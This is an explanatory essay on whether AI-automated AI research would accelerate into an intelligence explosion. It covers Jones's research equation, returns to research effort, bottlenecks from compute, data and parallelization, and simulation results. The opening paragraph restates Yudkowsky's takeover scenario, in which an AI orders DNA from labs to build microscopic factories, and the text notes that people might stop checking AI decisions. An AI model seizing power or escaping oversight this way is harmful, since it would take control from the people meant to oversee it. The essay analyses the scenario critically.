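In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build microscopic factories. Besides intelligence, the AI needs laboratories to accept its orders, the proteins to work almost at once, and nobody to intervene. Thorstad similarly asks for evidence that superintelligent systems would have the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom describes.

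The distinction between intelligence and power is a good reason to doubt that a more intelligent system would automatically take control. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI research would accelerate, because an AI company already gives its systems the computers and permissions that this research requires. People can also voluntarily give a system power if they find it useful enough to stop checking its decisions.

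### What would have to be measured

Philosophical argument can show that repeated self-improvement is possible and that it need not accelerate, but not how large the returns are. Researchers would have to measure how much an improvement in AI speeds up AI research, and how much more work the next equal improvement takes. If better AI makes research 20 percent faster but the next improvement takes 10 percent more work, that improvement will take less time than the last one. If those numbers are reversed, it will take longer. Measuring research output directly would also avoid the dispute over scales of intelligence.

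Researchers could also record the time between one generation of AI and the next, and how much of it is spent on thinking, running experiments and waiting for new chips. To test Christiano's view, they would need to track the speed-up while people were still doing part of the work.

As a test of his own view, Hanson asked believers in a local explosion to assemble data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI innovation bring unusually large and general gains. Finding out whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields would require testing AI systems in those fields, preferably on tasks that developers had not trained them to do.

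None of these measurements could settle how long high returns would last, because they would describe systems near today's level. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's example of Turing, that strong returns at one point do not guarantee strong returns later, would apply to them too. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements with each new generation of AI.

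## Mathematical models of AI research done by AI

Whether AI research would accelerate by itself depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. The economist Charles Jones published an equation containing both quantities in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

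### Jones's equation

Let A be the quality of a technology and L the number of researchers working on it. In the form that Ord gives, Jones's equation is

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, a team has to quadruple to work twice as fast, because people repeat one another's experiments and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or percentage improvement per year:

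growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β is 1, the number of researchers stays the same, and the technology is improving by 10 percent a year. When it is twice as good, it will be improving by 5 percent a year.

A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain exponential growth if β is above zero. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which keeps supplying more researchers. The growth rate stays constant when the increase in L^λ offsets the increase in A^β, which happens when A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as L. That ratio is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, the technology doubles twice, becoming four times as good, in the time it takes the research workforce to double once.

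*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r by cumulative effort, so a year's work by 200 people counts twice as much as a year's work by 100. It uses cumulative effort because technology builds on all the work so far, and doubling a company's staff doesn't immediately make its product twice as good. If the workforce has long grown at a steady rate, defining r by current effort gives the same number.

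### When AI supplies the research labour

In Jones's model, better technology adds researchers only by supporting a larger population. Once AI can do all of AI research, the connection is direct. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, and better software lets it run each AI researcher on half as many. It can now run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues put this into the equation and get

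growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A now has two effects. The doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. If r is exactly 1, AI keeps improving at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1 the rate falls.

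Human population once grew through a similar loop, in which more people had more ideas about farming, and those ideas helped feed more people. Davidson and colleagues report that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the first century. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

In terms of this equation, Bostrom's explosive case makes the strong assumption that ideas never become harder to find. Recalcitrance in that case is inversely proportional to intelligence, which corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of zero. The case where the AI gained a constant 10 points a year corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 2, so r is one half.

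Below, r always means λ ÷ β, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ otherwise. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, λ ÷ β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

The weakest step is the assumption that L grows in proportion to A. This makes sense when better software only lets a company run more copies of the same AI. But many improvements let it train a more capable AI on the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues still assume proportionality, but admit that this is questionable. The assumption might be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ord says that the model describes a "labour explosion", and treats it as a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. It is a lower bound only if the model has the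 returns to research right.

AI could design better chips as well as better software, and both would enlarge the AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues therefore add the r values of the two loops. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, neither loop could accelerate by itself, but together they could, because the total is 1.2. The combined loop might still be slow, since an r above 1 means only that each doubling takes less time than the last.

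### How quickly progress would speed up

Chan and colleagues give an example in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double the efficiency of AI training. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start.

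This result depends on λ and β separately, as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate one another's work. In Ord's version of the equation, λ can't be above 1. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and varies the exponents.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
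|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | About 3,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months | About 15 million-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Never | – |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 119% | Never | – |

The first three rows have the same r, but the third takes more than twice as long as the first and needs a far larger improvement in software. In the bottom row, where r is 0.8, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly, with successive doublings taking 4.5, 5.4, 6.4, 7.6 and 9 months.

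The length of the first doubling also matters. If efficiency only triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a doubling takes about 7.6 months, and the 17 months in the example become 29. But the example leaves out any sudden gain from automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of expert researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. The company's human research staff numbers in the thousands. Such an increase in research labor could make progress much faster at the start, even if r were below 1 and progress then slowed.

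### Why the time per round matters

In the top row of the table, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line (an asymptote) that lies only two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Ord shows that this result depends on assuming that improvement is continuous and that every gain speeds up research immediately.

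In practice, AI improvement comes in rounds. A company must train a system, test it and put it to work before the system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to the howl from a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume climbs in steps, although it seems to rise smoothly.

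If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to AI quality, so quality can't become infinite by then. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite total time and quality to grow without limit over those rounds.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year. The total is

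2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

and the model implies infinite speed after four years. Rounds that merely keep getting shorter aren't enough. If they lasted 2 years, then 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, the total would eventually pass any number of years, and there would be no asymptote.

Growth can still be faster than exponential even if every round takes the same time. The table compares two imaginary AI systems that both start with a quality of 1. The first improves every six months, by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, then 16. The second gains only 1 point per round, but its rounds last 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving.

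| Month | Six-month rounds with growing gains | Halving rounds that each add 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 18 | 64 | 3 |
| 21 | 64 | 4 |
| 22.5 | 64 | 5 |
| 24 | 1,024 | Infinite |

Only the second system has a vertical asymptote, but it stays far behind the first until just before it gets there. Reaching the asymptote would take infinitely many rounds, which no real system could complete, so the first system is more worrying. Even steady growth could be dramatic. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated again, companies would still make ten years of progress every year.

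Ord thinks rounds probably have a minimum length. Some parts of AI development already have very short rounds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software around it in seconds, but the gains from this probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He suggests that progress might speed up while automation shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off.

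In the later part of Chan and colleagues' example, a doubling takes two weeks, but a large training run can last three months. The company would have to make training much shorter or get several doublings from each run.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar limit with a different model. Its "reproduction number" is the amount by which an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, divided by the rate at which research becomes harder. This number works much like the k of Fermi's reactor. If it is 2, the effect of a small improvement can at most double in each development cycle, however much effort the company adds. Amplification can then speed up further only if the cycle gets shorter or the reproduction number rises.

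Burtsev also finds that several companies together can pass the threshold even if none does alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's published research and tools. Their combined number is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass between them. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen across an industry without the single runaway project that Hanson rejected.

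### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation implies that, as long as λ is above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. This implication matters little at ordinary rates of growth, but Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that it can't be right. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

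AI research has the same problem. Some of the calculations in an experiment can't begin until earlier ones have finished, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one shorter. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research labour people or AI systems can use at once. He uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that raises this ceiling, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

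If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard model holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the ceiling could make progress slow down even though r is still 1.39. Suppose the AI workforce has reached the ceiling, and each doubling of software quality raises the ceiling by 50 percent. The extra usable labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.5^1.40, or about 1.76, while harder ideas slow it by a factor of 2^1.01, or about 2.01. Each doubling then takes about 14 percent longer than the last. The ceiling would have to rise by about 65 percent with each doubling to keep the pace constant.

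Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises or how close AI companies are to it. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share records directly. That might raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, by becoming better at choosing experiments. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

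### A simulation with uncertain inputs

The examples so far use a single value for each quantity, though nobody knows the right values. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, runs Jones's model many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Each run starts when AI can fully automate AI research, which Davidson and Houlden define as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

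| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of pace for each doubling of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far below the 900-fold increase in labour because experiments also need computing power and researchers duplicate work. In a simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. The model uses a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

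The room for improvement is the most speculative input. Forethought estimates that training the first such AI would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. It guesses that the best possible software could be 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as human learning, because people see little data, spend much of their lives on other subjects and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. Multiplying the two ranges gives a possible improvement of 10^6 to 10^16 times. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year from software and computing power combined.

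The simulation gives the following probabilities.

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to about 60 and 20 percent and warns against relying heavily on the exact numbers. Progress from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT took three years. The simulated progress would start from AI that already matches expert researchers.

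The one-year figures seem to depend little on feedback. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The range for the initial speed-up alone gives a 60 percent chance of at least a sixfold speed-up, and a 17 percent chance of the twentyfold speed-up needed for ten years of progress. The simulation's results are almost the same, so the runs that accelerate and those that slow down seem to roughly cancel out. With the median inputs, each doubling at first takes 97 percent as long as the last, compared with 76 percent in Chan and colleagues' example. Doubts about the eightfold initial speed-up therefore apply to the 60 percent estimate as well.

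Feedback matters more for the shorter period. Even the largest initial speed-up, 32-fold, would alone produce only about five years of progress in four months. The 12 percent chance of at least ten years must therefore come from runs in which progress kept accelerating.

Forethought also tried two variations. In one, the company uses part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before it can do all of it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent. This variation also uses a higher r and more room for improvement, because it starts earlier, so the increase may not come from gradual automation itself. None of the versions includes Trammell's ceiling or a pause for safety checks. The fixed stock of chips is a cautious assumption, because companies would probably keep adding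 more.

### Where the models stop holding

All these models fail at some point. No software could make a pocket calculator as capable as a human expert, so r must eventually fall below 1. Each round of improvement must also take some time. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such equations mainly against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. Limited computing power and tasks that AI can't do might end the acceleration even sooner.

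Sometimes a result is infinite only because of the measure chosen. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task, even though it could still be worse than a person at everything else.

A model that eventually fails can still be useful if it holds for long enough. Chan and colleagues' example needs only a 370-fold improvement in software to reach ten times the original pace, and Forethought estimates that at least a million-fold is possible. But the example assumes that r stays at 1.39 throughout, whereas Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r fell that way in the example, progress would peak at about five times the original pace with Forethought's median limit, and would reach roughly ten times only with the most distant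 one. Forethought concedes that r might fall much sooner than this, or might stay near its starting value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, in which case the estimate of 17 months would barely change.

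## Models of what could hold the process back

Jones's equation treats research as a single kind of labour, so enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of anything else. Real projects also need experiments, data and perhaps some work that only people can do, and any of these can become a bottleneck. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, and AI learns to do half the work. Even if AI does its half instantly, the person still needs 50 days for the rest, so the pace only doubles. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of the work.

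| Share of the work AI can do | Pace if AI is ten times as fast as a person | Pace if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

However fast AI becomes, it can't make this research ten times as fast until it can do at least 90 percent of the work.

The example makes the strict assumption that every project needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, people use more of whatever has become cheaper. If AI made programming free, researchers might test an idea in a simulation and run fewer expensive experiments. The more of this switching is possible, the less a bottleneck limits progress.

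### Weak links

Economists measure how easily companies can switch between inputs with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose the price of computing power falls by 10 percent relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, companies will use about 5 percent more computing power per worker, and if σ is 2, about 20 percent more. When σ is 1 or higher, a large enough supply of one input can make up for any shortage of another. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other is available.

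In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea to AI. They started from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower ones, including many services, grows. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The three economists found that AI could cause explosive growth if it did all the work of producing both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might otherwise prevent it.

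Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the essential but slow tasks "weak links". Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table shows the increase in output for three shares of the American economy: software, which is about 2 percent; all the thinking work people could do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third; and half of the economy.

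| σ | Software (2%) | Thinking work (33%) | Half of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely productive thinking would raise output by only about 18 percent. Their evidence includes studies of how firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that computer chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as expected if σ is below 1. But the 18 percent figure leaves out the extra output from the half of all paid labour that would be free to move into the remaining tasks.

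They then simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite just before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

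These numbers come from a preliminary draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, cites 13 percent by 2040 for the fastest scenario. Its author expects automation to come sooner and predicts at least 30 percent. The historical pace of automation is also uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true rate was half that estimate, there is almost no evidence that machines improved faster than people in American business as a whole.

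In the slower simulation, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 3 percent of the tasks. Economists might therefore be unable to tell from the next few decades of statistics whether a permanent bottleneck exists.

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that an attacker has to damage only one link in a chain. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to the economy but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

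Jones and Tonetti's weak links include looking after dementia patients and rewiring old buildings, which are not part of AI research. A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin while most of the economy's weak links remained, but it would still have to overcome those in AI research itself.

### Capability and efficiency in AI research

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, models those links in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He objects that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

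His model separates two kinds of AI progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, so getting better at a task it can already do counts as efficiency. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

The table uses Tadepalli's formula, and his σ of 0.61 between research tasks, to calculate the total research effort of a company with 100 human researchers, measured in human researchers.

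| Share of tasks AI can do | AI supplies the work of 100 researchers | AI supplies the work of 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | About 550 |
| 90% | 200 | About 6,800 |

The company needs both more AI labour and AI that can do more of the tasks. Extending AI to more tasks makes no difference in the left column, because the same small AI workforce is spread over more tasks. In the top row, multiplying AI labour by a hundred less than triples the total, because people still have to do half of the tasks. Even infinitely many AI researchers would raise the total in that row to only about 590.

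Tadepalli turns this into two conditions. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these returns are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ (β × (1 − σ))

If η is 1, the efficiency returns are r. The capability returns are higher when σ is higher, because the tasks left to people then limit the other tasks less. AI never does every task in this model, but an explosion requires only that the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. This is a weaker condition than the full automation that Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised.

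Nobody can observe these exponents directly, but Tadepalli shows that they can be estimated from growth rates. Efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. He combines four estimates of efficiency into a growth rate of 0.92 a year, meaning AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient annually. Research staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

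Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He then uses the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's tests to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. From this, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, and that the capability returns are 3.45.

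The 96 tasks are the weakest part of this calculation. METR assembled them to test AI systems, so they may not reflect how researchers spend their time. Some short tasks, such as deciding which of two projects to drop, may also be harder for AI than long ones.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| Returns above 1 | Share of runs |
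|---|---|
| Both (an intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy and too backward-looking to support a precise probability. The ranges are wide, with capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22 and efficiency returns between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95 percent of runs.

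The 49 percent also includes runs in which progress barely accelerates. If the lower of the two returns is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes progress only about 5 percent faster in the long run. Reaching ten times the original pace would then take about 47 doublings. By that point, AI would be at least 10^15 times as efficient, close to the most distant limit considered in Forethought's simulation. Tadepalli's best estimates therefore meet his definition of an intelligence explosion but don't imply that years of progress would soon take only months.

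He concludes more firmly that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of runs. Efficiency growth is also the input researchers know least about. One study of the falling price of running AI implies a rate of 1.17 a year, while another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies 0.09. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Knowing the efficiency growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 percent.

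If AI chose research projects better than any human, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task, which may understate how much better choices would speed up everything else. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both returns were high.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test an idea for a better training method on a smaller model to find out whether it works. If chips limit the number of these experiments, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this bottleneck among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

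Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, or how well extra thinking can replace experiments. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, σ must be high.

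On this simple measure they did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. If that is right, extra researchers could make up for a fixed supply of computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully, and a software intelligence explosion would need only an r above 1.

The conclusion reverses if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's second version counts how many experiments of nearly that size a company could run. Because training runs grew quickly, these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. This suggests that they had no good substitute for large experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

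If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too. Better software doesn't help, because it makes computing power go further for experiments and for the largest training runs equally. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as AI improved that a fixed number of human researchers could have started one without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

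Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its R&D computing power that year for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

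The main question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If trials at a thousandth of the size of the largest run are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized trial. If AI then made trials at a ten-thousandth of the size equally reliable, the same chips could run ten times as many. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but may learn little from them about what works at ever larger scales.

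AI companies could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI agents instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

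Even if σ were zero, progress would continue, because companies keep buying chips and can therefore run more experiments each year. The bottleneck would tie the pace of research to the growth in computing power, and AI researchers could speed it up only by helping to produce more or better chips.

### Data and short-lived gains

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are. In fields with quick, clear tests of success, such as mathematics, programming and much of AI research, developers can partly avoid this problem by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow, expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues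 cite evidence that most improvements in algorithms help models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

A data shortage that affected some fields more than others could make AI progress accelerate unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly improves at making algorithms more efficient while its other abilities improve much more slowly.

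The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI repeatedly halves the computing power that process needs, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, but never below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect spurts because AI will probably help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where they take many, such as designing a new kind of model. Some of these improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

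Researchers can avoid modeling every bottleneck by trying to measure how much AI improvements speed up research once all the bottlenecks have had their effect. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. From engineers' reports, they roughly estimate that the increase per point has been about 9 percent since AI coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

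### Feedback through chips and investment

Over several years, AI could also help design chips, build factories and earn the money to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds these effects to a model of the whole economy. Progress in one research field makes research in others more productive, so better AI helps design better chips, which can run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

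*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the researchers' own summary of their work, reports a surprisingly low threshold for explosive growth. Automating 8 percent of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough to double long-run growth, and automating 13 percent would make it explosive. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly for chips than in other fields.

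Their most striking simulation combines full automation of software research with 5 percent automation everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, output doesn't become infinite until nearly 2060.

Much of the difference comes from σ. Davidson and colleagues set it to 1 in this simulation, which means more AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. Suppose AI does 5 percent of the economy's tasks and becomes a million times as productive at them, and nothing else changes. If σ is 1, output doubles, and further gains in AI would keep raising it. If σ is 0.5, output rises by only about 5 percent and can go no higher. The six-year result also assumes that AI can already do all software research at the start, whereas Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on past decades.

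Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as illustrative and agree that bottlenecks are important. They also show that growth can still be explosive with σ below 1 if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the 100-day project, AI would have to keep taking over parts of the 50 days of human work instead of only speeding up its own half. But Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow everything else. An economy just above the threshold could also take many decades to approach the infinite point.

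The investment loop can start inside a single company, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still fund most of the companies' spending.

These loops are slower than the software loop but could keep progress accelerating after the software loop stalls. More chips would allow more experiments, which AI researchers would lack according to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. But an acceleration that depended on new hardware would probably take years rather than months, and it would be much harder to hide than one entirely in software.

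## Estimates from past research of whether progress would speed up

Economists estimate the returns to research effort, r, by comparing how fast a technology improved in the past with how fast the effort behind it grew. If r is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate. For AI, most central estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.9, and several known biases are large enough to move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

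### Moore's law

The usual method comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people researching it. They found that research productivity had fallen sharply in almost every case they studied.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a computer chip to double about every two years. In the 2017 working-paper version, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided the total by the average income of male graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 this number grew 18-fold, yet chips improved no faster. Progress per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

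Thorstad criticised Bostrom's example of an explosion by pointing to the growing research effort needed to improve chips. But r can stay far above 1 even as ideas become harder to find. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, so r was about 5. If AI had been doing the research, and each doubling of transistors had also doubled the AI workforce, progress would have accelerated.

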